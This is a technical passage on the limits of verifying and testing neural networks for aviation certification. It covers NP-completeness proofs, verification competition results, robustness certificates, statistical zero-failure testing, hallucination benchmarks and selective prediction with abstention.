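Katz and colleagues prove that finding a counterexample is NP-complete for networks of this kind. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logic puzzle for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds.

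The proof turns any such puzzle into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one relu unit can compute a clause:

*y* = 1 − relu(1 − (*a* + (1 − *b*) + *c*)).

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all *n* clauses, and further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The sum can reach *n* (up to a small tolerance) only if the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

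This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable. At the 2026 verification competition, four programs settled all 100 properties in a set made from random puzzles with up to 100 letters. But the time a proof will take is hard to predict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with six image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs possible. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, a leading verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, and the share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. A timeout is awkward for an applicant seeking certification because it is neither a pass nor a failure.

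### What verifiers have proved

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

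Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They found real faults too, including an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Another property failed on 35 networks because the specification was at fault; they later judged the behaviour acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

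Verification has become much faster. In 2017, checking one property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the checks on four more timed out. At the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per property, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property. The property held in 139 of them and failed in 47.

The competition has run every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets, 24 of them in the regular track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the regular track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its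 results on some of the problem sets.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
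| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Generated images of an obstacle | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers handled the network with 138 million parameters without difficulty, partly because some of the properties they checked let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use the same attention mechanism as language models, which is harder to bound. Their designers had cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

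### Robustness certificates

Most image properties in the competition are about robustness. The set *X* contains every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of a given labelled photograph, and *Y* contains the outputs that rank the correct label highest. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, a single step of brightness.

Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one classifier trained this way labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5% for changes of that size.

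Randomised smoothing is an alternative for networks that are too large to analyse from their weights. The system runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added to the pixels, and outputs the most frequent label. Suppose the network gives this label with a probability *p* above one half, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. No change to the image smaller than

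*R* = *s* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can then alter the majority label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The reason is that changing the image merely shifts the cloud of noisy copies. After a small shift the old and new clouds still overlap so much that the majority can't flip.

The system can't compute *p* exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample, and the certificate therefore holds only with high probability. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, *s* = 0.25, and 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label "clear", then *p* is above 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and *R* is about 0.62. Raising the confidence to 99.9999999% reduces *R* only to 0.51.

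The weakness is that *R* is small. It limits the total change to the image, and a change of 0.62 spread evenly over a million pixels moves each pixel by about a sixth of one brightness step. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network, so at ten images a second, a vote over 1,000 copies takes 10,000 runs a second. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method scales to large transformers but requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs.

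### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so the running program can violate a property that was correctly proved. Consider a network with one hidden unit, *h* = relu(*x* + 16,777,216), and the output *y* = *h* − 16,777,216. For *x* between 0 and 1, *y* equals *x* exactly in real arithmetic, so *y* is provably at least 0.5 whenever *x* is. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the computer rounds the sum back down to 16,777,216 and *y* is 0 for every such *x*.

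Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such an extreme bias, but small rounding errors can matter whenever an output is close to the limit. The verifier also makes rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

The problem persisted in the 2026 competition. On a set of 50 properties about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while two other verifiers each produced 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and refuted. The rules permit this because a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 earns full points but does not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the reference program that checks the counterexamples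 also rounds. A verifier can avoid much of the difficulty by including rounding errors in its bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does this when running on ordinary processors, according to its developers.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. But a program that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 200. The set's designers had removed nearly all cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound programs.

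Vibecheck, the runner-up, made no recorded errors in the regular track, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. A regulator would have trouble judging such a program by its development process. A proof that a second, simpler program can check would be a better basis for trust, and the competition's organisers name this as a long-term goal.

### The missing specification

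Even a fast, sound verifier that handles rounding exactly can't rule out hallucination in the approach camera, because no formula defines the set *X* of all images of an unoccupied runway. Verifiers prove robustness instead, because a small neighbourhood around a known photograph is easy to define.

Robustness differs from correctness. A network that reports an obstacle in every image is perfectly robust, since no change to the input alters its output. A certificate for images close to a labelled photograph does establish that the network's answer is right, because a person supplied the label. Images captured in flight have no labels, so if the network mistakes a patch of wet tarmac for a truck, a certificate computed for that image can establish only that the network would make the same mistake on all very similar images.

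The neighbourhoods are also extremely small. One problem set in the competition involves a camera moving indoors. The winner proved 93 of its 100 properties, for camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. An airliner on approach at 70 metres per second covers that distance in about a seventh of a microsecond, while its camera frames are a tenth of a second apart.

A robustness property for an object detector can rule out missed detections without ruling out hallucinated objects. The competition includes a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used detector. The property requires that under small changes to the image, at least one box still identifies the original object with sufficient confidence, and the winner proved it in 66 of 72 cases. A network that kept the correct box but added ten boxes for objects that weren't there would still satisfy the property.

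Researchers have tried to fill the gap by using another network to define the images. In one problem set, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. A similar problem set covers a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Nine verifiers settled all 60 of its properties, proving 59 and refuting one. These properties are closer to what a regulator wants, but they cover only images that the generator can produce, which exclude an unfamiliar baggage tractor unless the generator learned to draw it.

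Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe methods that work backwards, from a set of outputs to the inputs that cause them. For the camera, such a method could compute the set of all images that trigger an obstacle report, expressed as a long list of inequalities between pixel values. Someone would still have to decide whether every image that satisfies them shows an obstacle.

The gap is wider for language models. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) notes that properties of generated content are harder to define than properties of a label, and that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, compared with at most 138 million in the competition. For the maintenance assistant, *X* would be every way an engineer might describe a fault and *Y* every answer that the manual supports, and there is no formula for either set. Checking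 each answer as it appears avoids the need to define *X*, but it proves nothing about the network.

### Guardrail classifiers

Kezins and colleagues tried to work around the lack of a specification for text. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen text for a language model and flag any text whose harm score exceeds a threshold. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic language.

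They did not verify the whole network. A transformer turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its representation, and only the last step computes the score from it. That step is simple: a weighted sum *z* = *b* + Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, followed by a function that converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 and always rises with *z*. Kezins and colleagues collected the representations of 10,000 known toxic prompts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ in each direction. The lowest *z* in the box is

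*z*_min = *b* + Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ),

so a single calculation settles whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts.

Every box failed for all three classifiers, including the Llama classifier, which had caught all 100 toxic prompts in an ordinary test. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee. The failures are less informative than this conclusion suggests, because some of the 10,000 prompts themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A single box around all the prompts therefore had to fail, and running the classifiers on the prompts would have shown that.

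It is also unclear whether the failing points correspond to any prompt. Many points in a box may not, and Kezins and colleagues state that they cannot turn a counterexample back into words. For the Llama classifier, even a successful proof would have covered only 23% of the toxic prompts held back for testing, because the single box did not contain the rest.

They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the representations and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions and are not detection rates for toxic prompts. An airline could apply the same method to a classifier that flags unsupported repair steps, but a proof about a box of representations would not show which sentences fall inside the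 box.

### Small controllers with physical specifications

Proof is most convincing where the inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers can state in those terms what must never happen, as with ACAS Xu. The condition "the other aircraft is within this distance, at these angles and speeds" defines a set *X* of inputs exactly, and the proof covers all of *X*, not just inputs near some examples.

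Another problem set in the 2026 competition covers the entire range of states that a controlled machine can be in. Each network combines a controller, a model of how the machine moves and a certificate function that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every state marked safe satisfies the safety limits, and that the next state after it is also marked safe. If both hold, a machine that starts in a state marked safe stays within the safety limits at every later step. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 cases, and both statements held in six of them.

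Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of the properties to be verified require the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings shift, or to stay in an expected range for given readings. Seven verifiers proved or disproved all 62 properties. Each of the 17 that failed comes with a specific input that violates it, which engineers can examine.

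These proofs depend on the physical model. In the table's drone example, the equations of motion are a small network trained to imitate the drone, so the stability proof applies to this model of the drone. For ACAS Xu, the proofs establish which advice the networks give, but Katz and colleagues leave for future work a proof that following the advice avoids a collision.

The proofs also assume that the inputs are true. If a sensor reports an intruder that doesn't exist, an ACAS Xu network will correctly advise a turn away from it, and no proven property is violated. A designer can allow for this by specifying that, for every possible obstacle report, true or false, the commanded manoeuvre stays within limits of bank angle, speed and height that the aircraft can safely fly. Current verifiers could probably prove or disprove such a property for a small controller with few inputs. This guarantee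 would limit what a phantom obstacle can make the aircraft do, but it would not reduce the number of phantoms the sensor reports.

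## What testing can show about rare failures

To measure how often the vision network reports phantom obstacles, testers run it on realistic images with known correct answers and count its mistakes. They don't need a formula that defines an empty runway. But safety targets concern failures so rare that a test of practical size will usually contain none, so a test without failures can mean either that the network is good enough or that the test was too short.

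### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a network fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is small when *p* is large, so a clean run is evidence against large values of *p*. A tester can reject every *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*

and conclude with confidence 1 − *a* that the true rate is lower. The usual choice is *a* = 0.05, or 95% confidence, which means that a network with a rate of exactly *p* would pass by luck one time in twenty. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the condition becomes *n* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*p*, or about 3/*p*. Supporting a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials.

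The table applies this to the usual targets for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures, counting each hour as one trial and assuming that tests run day and night.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

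If one failure occurs during the test, the tester can reject only values of *p* that would produce at most one failure with a probability of 5% or less. This raises the required test time from 3/*p* to about 4.74/*p* hours. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours then takes 4.74 billion hours, or 541,000 years with one unit. If the failure came in the last hour of a 3-billion-hour test, the lowest failure rate the tester could claim would rise from 1 to about 1.6 per billion hours.

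Fixing the fault does not restore the original figure. Developers usually fix a network by retraining it, which can change every weight, so the earlier failure-free hours were recorded on a different network and, strictly, the count restarts from zero. Hours in service can add to the total, but an applicant for a first approval has none.

The formula also requires independent trials, which are easy to overcount. Suppose a supplier records 10,000 approaches of two minutes each, at ten images a second, and the network reports no phantoms. The 1,200 images from one approach show the same runway in the same light, so they are not independent. If whole approaches are the independent trials, the lowest rate the result supports is three phantoms in 10,000 approaches. Counting all 12 million images as independent trials would wrongly give a rate of one phantom in 4 million images.

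### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical test can establish such rates for any software. They treat software failures as random because the inputs that trigger a fault arrive at random. Their example requires a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. At ten inputs a second, this allows fewer than three failures in a million billion inputs. A program that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. That is 1.14 million years on one unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units running at once.

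They also examined two ways of shortening the test. One uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement that developers see as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

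The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But to confirm independence, a tester must look for joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures that were too rare to measure. Researchers could measure joint failures in less reliable programs, and there the independence assumption was inaccurate. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, which produced far more joint failures than independence predicts.

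Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. With one input an hour in service and a tenth of a second per test, their ten-hour requirement would take 32 years of testing on one computer. The maintenance assistant resembles such a system, and 1,000 computers would cut the time to 12 days. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. An engineer who spent one minute on each of the 10 billion answers would need 19,000 years to read them.

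With the growth in computing power, a similar exception now applies to the vision network. Three billion hours at ten images a second come to about 10¹⁴ images, which 10,000 graphics processors, each handling 1,000 images a second, could process in about four months. But nobody has three billion hours of recorded approaches, or people to label them. Simulated images would be cheaper, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator reproduces the real camera images that cause the network to make mistakes.

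Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators must either accept a more modest reliability figure for such software or give up measuring its reliability by experiment. Aviation in effect took the second option when it decided to rely on design assurance levels. The usual reply is that testing doesn't have to establish the required reliability alone. Suppose a phantom can cause a catastrophe only if a separate limiter on the aircraft's manoeuvres also fails. If analysis shows that the limiter fails in at most one phantom out of 100,000, then a rate of one phantom per 10,000 hours is low enough to limit catastrophes to one per billion hours. Testing for that rate takes 30,000 hours without a phantom, or 12.5 days with 100 units.

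The reply is sound, but it moves the problem to the limiter, whose figure must hold in exactly those situations where the network has already failed. No feasible test of the two together can confirm that figure, so engineers must justify it from the design, for instance by proving that the limiter's behaviour does not depend on the camera.

Other specialists take similar positions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical in many. He warns that where measurement is possible, developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities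 to reduce risk. Testing can realistically provide evidence when failures need only be rarer than one in 10,000 or 100,000 hours.

### Coverage and the choice of test cases

Testers of conventional software can also measure structural coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests execute. A statement that no test reaches may hide a fault or perform a function nobody asked for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this measure fails for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The network runs the same multiplications whether the runway is empty or occupied, and its output depends on the numbers being multiplied.

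Without a useful measure of coverage, the evidence depends on the test cases. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, requires applicants to validate performance on data that developers kept out of training and that reflect operational conditions. The test must also include those conditions in the same proportions as in operation. Suppose the network reports a phantom in one of 1,000 approaches at night in rain, and in one of 100,000 otherwise. If night rain makes up 1% of the test, the expected rate is about 2 phantoms per 100,000 approaches. If it makes up 10% of operations, the expected rate in service is about 11 per 100,000. A larger test with the same proportions would not reveal the difference.

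It is hard to show that a data set is representative. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a research project on the approval of machine learning, identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods its researchers tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation. A supplier also has the fewest recordings of the rare conditions that matter most for safety.

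### Errors by labellers and automatic judges

A test result also depends on who decides which outputs are wrong. For images, this is usually a person who labels them in advance. If labellers overlook one real vehicle in every 10,000 images, a perfect detector will appear to report one phantom in every 10,000. Disagreements between detector and label are few enough to re-examine individually, which solves this problem. However, this check cannot reveal cases where the labeller and the network made the same mistake, such as both mistaking a patch of wet tarmac for a truck.

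For text, testers often use another language model as the judge because people are too slow. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate, *f* the share of supported answers that the judge wrongly flags, and *m* the share of hallucinations that it misses. The measured rate is then

*q* = *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*.

With *f* = 1% and *m* = 10%, an assistant that never hallucinates has a measured hallucination rate of 1%, and one that hallucinates once in 10,000 answers has a measured rate of 1.009%. To tell them apart, the tester would need to know *f* to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, which would take millions of reliably labeled answers.

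People can remove the false alarms by re-checking the flagged answers, about 10,000 in a test with a million answers. The missed hallucinations are harder to find because they are among the 990,000 answers that the judge passed. If engineers read 3,000 of those and find no hallucinations, the zero-failure formula supports a claim of at most one hallucination in 1,000 passed answers. Without other evidence, the 987,000 unread answers don't strengthen that claim. To support a limit of one in 100,000, engineers would have to read 300,000 passed answers and find no hallucinations.

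A tester could draw a stronger conclusion from the judge's verdicts if a separate study showed that it catches, say, at least 90% of hallucinations. A million answers without a confirmed hallucination would then support a rate of at most about 3.3 in a million. But the study would have to include the kinds of hallucination this assistant produces. If the judge always overlooks misread torque units, for example, a larger test will not reveal them.

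A model's measured hallucination rate can change greatly with the test. The software company Vectara ranks language models by how often their summaries contain material that the source text does not support. Its August 2025 ranking, which used Vectara's own detection model as the judge, gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high a hallucination rate of 0.8%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites the limitations of current detection methods and introduces FaithJudge, a language-model judge that works from examples of hallucinations labelled by people. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, the maintenance assistant's design.) The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists the same model at 12.52%. The change of judge does not explain all of the fifteenfold gap, because the newer ranking also adds question answering and the description of data tables. A supplier who could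 choose between the two tests could truthfully report either figure.

### Generalisation bounds

A network can perform well on its training examples and badly on new ones, because it may have memorised the examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits this gap. The simplest kind follows from the zero-failure formula. Suppose training could produce any of *M* different networks and ends with one that makes no mistakes on *n* training examples. A particular network with an error rate of *p* would achieve this by luck with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Since training chose the network after seeing the examples, we have to allow for luck in any of the *M* candidates. The condition becomes *M*(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *a*, so at 95% confidence the error rate is below about

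*p* = (ln *M* + 3)/*n*.

A network with 13,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^416,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 288,000. Dividing this by 10 million training examples gives an upper bound of about 2.9% on the error rate. For a network with 138 million weights, the same formula gives a bound of about 300, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A test on 10 million separate examples with no errors would support a bound of 3 in 10 million for either network.

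A separate test therefore gives a much stronger figure, but only if developers have not used the test data to make choices. If they try fifty versions of a network on the same test and keep the best, its score may be partly due to luck. A generalisation bound accounts for that kind of selection in advance, which helps explain why aviation guidance asks for one. EASA defines learning assurance partly in terms of sufficient generalisation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that objective LM-04 of its guidance calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds alongside empirical testing.

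One question for the two-year MLEAP project was whether applicants can meet this objective. EASA managed the project, and Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis carried it out (EASA, 2024). They applied several bounds, mostly more refined than the one above, to aviation tasks that included transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, which gave some confidence that test performance would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The researchers also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on them can generalise worse.

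The damage-detection task aimed for 95% accuracy, and the speech task allowed 10% of words to be wrong. A precise bound that guaranteed those figures on new data would be useful for an inspection aid whose results a person checks. It would still fall far short of guaranteeing no more than one failure in 100,000 hours. Like other statistical guarantees, the bounds also stop holding if operations change.

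### Measured hallucination rates in 2026

Current language models hallucinate far more often than these targets allow, though the published percentages measure different things. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), models answer factual questions from several professional fields and may decline. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. In December 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

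Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of around 57% (12 of the 21 responses that were not correct), far above that of the model with the lowest rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's rate was 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's, because it answered more often when uncertain, even though its overall benchmark score improved.

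OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the accompanying text, the benchmark seems to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, which have little to do with repair steps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the published figure for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and to ordinary noise between test runs.

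Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can calculate a confidence interval. A result of 4.2% would be compatible with true rates from under 3% to over 6% if there were 500 items, but only from about 4.0% to 4.4% if there were 50,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes another test, based on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI cautions that these cases are especially difficult and that the results are not estimates of the error rate in ordinary use. Such a test is good for comparing two models, but it can't show how often a model will fail in operation because its mix of cases is different. OpenAI also notes in the report, about a different set of tests, that observing no failures does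 not establish that the model will behave reliably in other settings.

Vectara's rankings are closer to the maintenance assistant's task because the model works from a supplied text. Vectara has replaced the older test with a harder one on a private set of articles, which number more than 7,700 according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Even if a model hallucinated on none of them, the result would show only that its hallucination rate is below about one in 2,600, and only for summaries of similar articles.

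Suppose engineers ask the assistant one question per flight hour. A hallucination rate of 0.8%, the lowest figure above, would mean 800 inventions per 100,000 hours, while the aviation target for major failures is fewer than one. Many inventions would be harmless, or a competent engineer would catch them. But the checks after the model would have to stop all but about one in 800, and the benchmarks don't measure whether they would.

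### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some methods can estimate failure rates too low for plain sampling to detect. Importance sampling makes dangerous cases common in the test and then corrects for this. It weights each failure by the probability of that case in real operation divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a certain combination of low sun and wet tarmac occurs in one of every 10,000 approaches, and the vision network reports a phantom in 1% of those. A tester simulates 10,000 approaches and includes the combination in half of them. The network reports about 50 phantoms. The tester weights each by 1/5,000, because the combination is 5,000 times as common in the simulation as in real approaches. The estimated rate is then (50 × 1/5,000) ÷ 10,000, or one phantom per million approaches. In 10,000 ordinary approaches, the tester would expect to see the combination once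 and would almost certainly see no phantom.

Importance sampling can precisely measure a danger that the tester thought to include, but it does not show that there are no others. The other 5,000 simulated approaches were ordinary and contained no phantoms. By the zero-failure formula, the phantom rate in ordinary approaches could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times the estimate.

Another method extrapolates from extreme cases. Suppose the vision network reports any obstacle that scores above a threshold of 0.9. A tester can record the highest score in each approach to an empty runway, even if it never reaches the threshold. If the highest score exceeds 0.5 in one approach out of 10, 0.6 in one out of 100 and 0.7 in one out of 1,000, continuing the pattern gives a score above 0.9 in one approach out of 100,000. The tester needs only a few thousand approaches to see the pattern,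 but has to assume that it continues. Butler and Finelli's objection to growth models applies here too, since nobody can check whether the pattern holds for the rare failures that matter. A phantom with a different cause, such as the communication fault in Tesla's cars, may not follow the pattern.

Neither method yields a guarantee. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found a way to prove that a language model's failure probability is at least a certain level, even if sampling has produced no failures. They fix one prompt and treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a word fragment. Multiplying the fragments' probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that answer. A judge marks partial answers as harmful, and an answer that has become harmful stays harmful however it continues. The true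 probability of a harmful answer must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the separate harmful branches found so far, because unexplored branches can only increase the total.

The tree is far too large to search in full, so the program needs to find harmful branches quickly. Nazeri and colleagues collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers and averaged the model's internal signals for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction that tends to indicate harmful text. The program first explores probable branches where the model's signals are close to this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful branches, but the bound remains valid.

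The experiments used small open models and four prompts that asked for harmful information, with ten combinations of sampling settings for each prompt. The tree search could generate only 1,000 fragments per run. With the same budget, plain sampling produced between about 10 and 100 complete answers per run, and none was harmful in any of the 40 runs. Sampling could therefore give only an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer, which ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. The tree search proved that this probability was above zero in 38 of the 40 runs. Its highest lower bound was 1.34 in a million, in a run where sampling gave an upper limit of 10%. Many of its other bounds were too small to matter in practice, and the smallest was less than one in 10³³.

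The guarantee depends on how the judge classifies answers. In three of the four experiments, the judge only checked for words on a list, so the proof shows that the model can produce one of those words, not that a person would consider the answer harmful. Each result also covers only one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts and to larger models.

A lower bound on the failure rate can disprove a certification claim but cannot support one. Suppose a supplier claims that the maintenance assistant invents a step in fewer than one in 10 million answers to a common question about a hydraulic leak. If a search finds answers with invented steps whose total probability is one in a million, the claim is false, and the supplier can examine those answers. If the search finds none, the claim could still be true or false.

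An upper limit is possible if the assistant has few possible answers. Suppose it can reply only with one of 5,000 procedure numbers. A computer can then calculate the probability of each reply to a given question, and an engineer who knows the right procedure can find the exact probability of a wrong reply, however small. The calculation would have to be repeated for every wording that engineers might use, and no complete list of those exists.

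## Guarantees for systems that may decline to answer

Labelled cases can be used to measure how often a finished system fails, and also to decide which outputs the system shows and which it withholds. In theory, a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining whenever it lacks knowledge. For a real network, statistical methods can use abstention to put an upper limit on the failure rate, without assuming anything about the network's weights or training. These methods require many labelled cases, and the system will withhold some correct answers.

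### Selective prediction and its two error rates

In selective prediction, the system gives each output a confidence score and shows the output only if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining outputs more reliable, but it reduces coverage, the share of cases the system answers. Research on the idea goes back to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may reject a case.

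A supplier can quote the resulting error rate as a share of all questions or as a share of the answers given. Suppose engineers ask the maintenance assistant 1,000 questions, it answers 200, and 20 of those answers contain an unsupported step. The error rate is 2% over all questions but 10% among the answers. If the assistant had also refused 150 of the 180 questions it answered correctly, the first rate would stay at 2%, while the second would rise to 40%.

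*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends using the error rate over all cases when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and the error rate among answered cases when each answer shown should carry little risk. An engineer who has received an answer needs the error rate among answered cases.

Their method can limit either the rate over all cases or the rate among answers. Let *L* be the loss from an output, between 0 and 1, and let *A* be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. The program uses a calibration set of labelled cases kept out of training to compute a number *E* for each new case. *E* is roughly the number of calibration cases divided by the total loss of those that would pass the threshold, and it is constructed so that *L* · *E* averages at most 1. To limit the rate over all cases to *a*, the system answers only if *E*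 is at least 1/*a*. Whenever it answers, *aE* is at least 1, so *L* · *A* never exceeds *a* · *L* · *E* and averages at most *a*. To limit the rate among answers, the program compares the values of *E* across a batch of cases.

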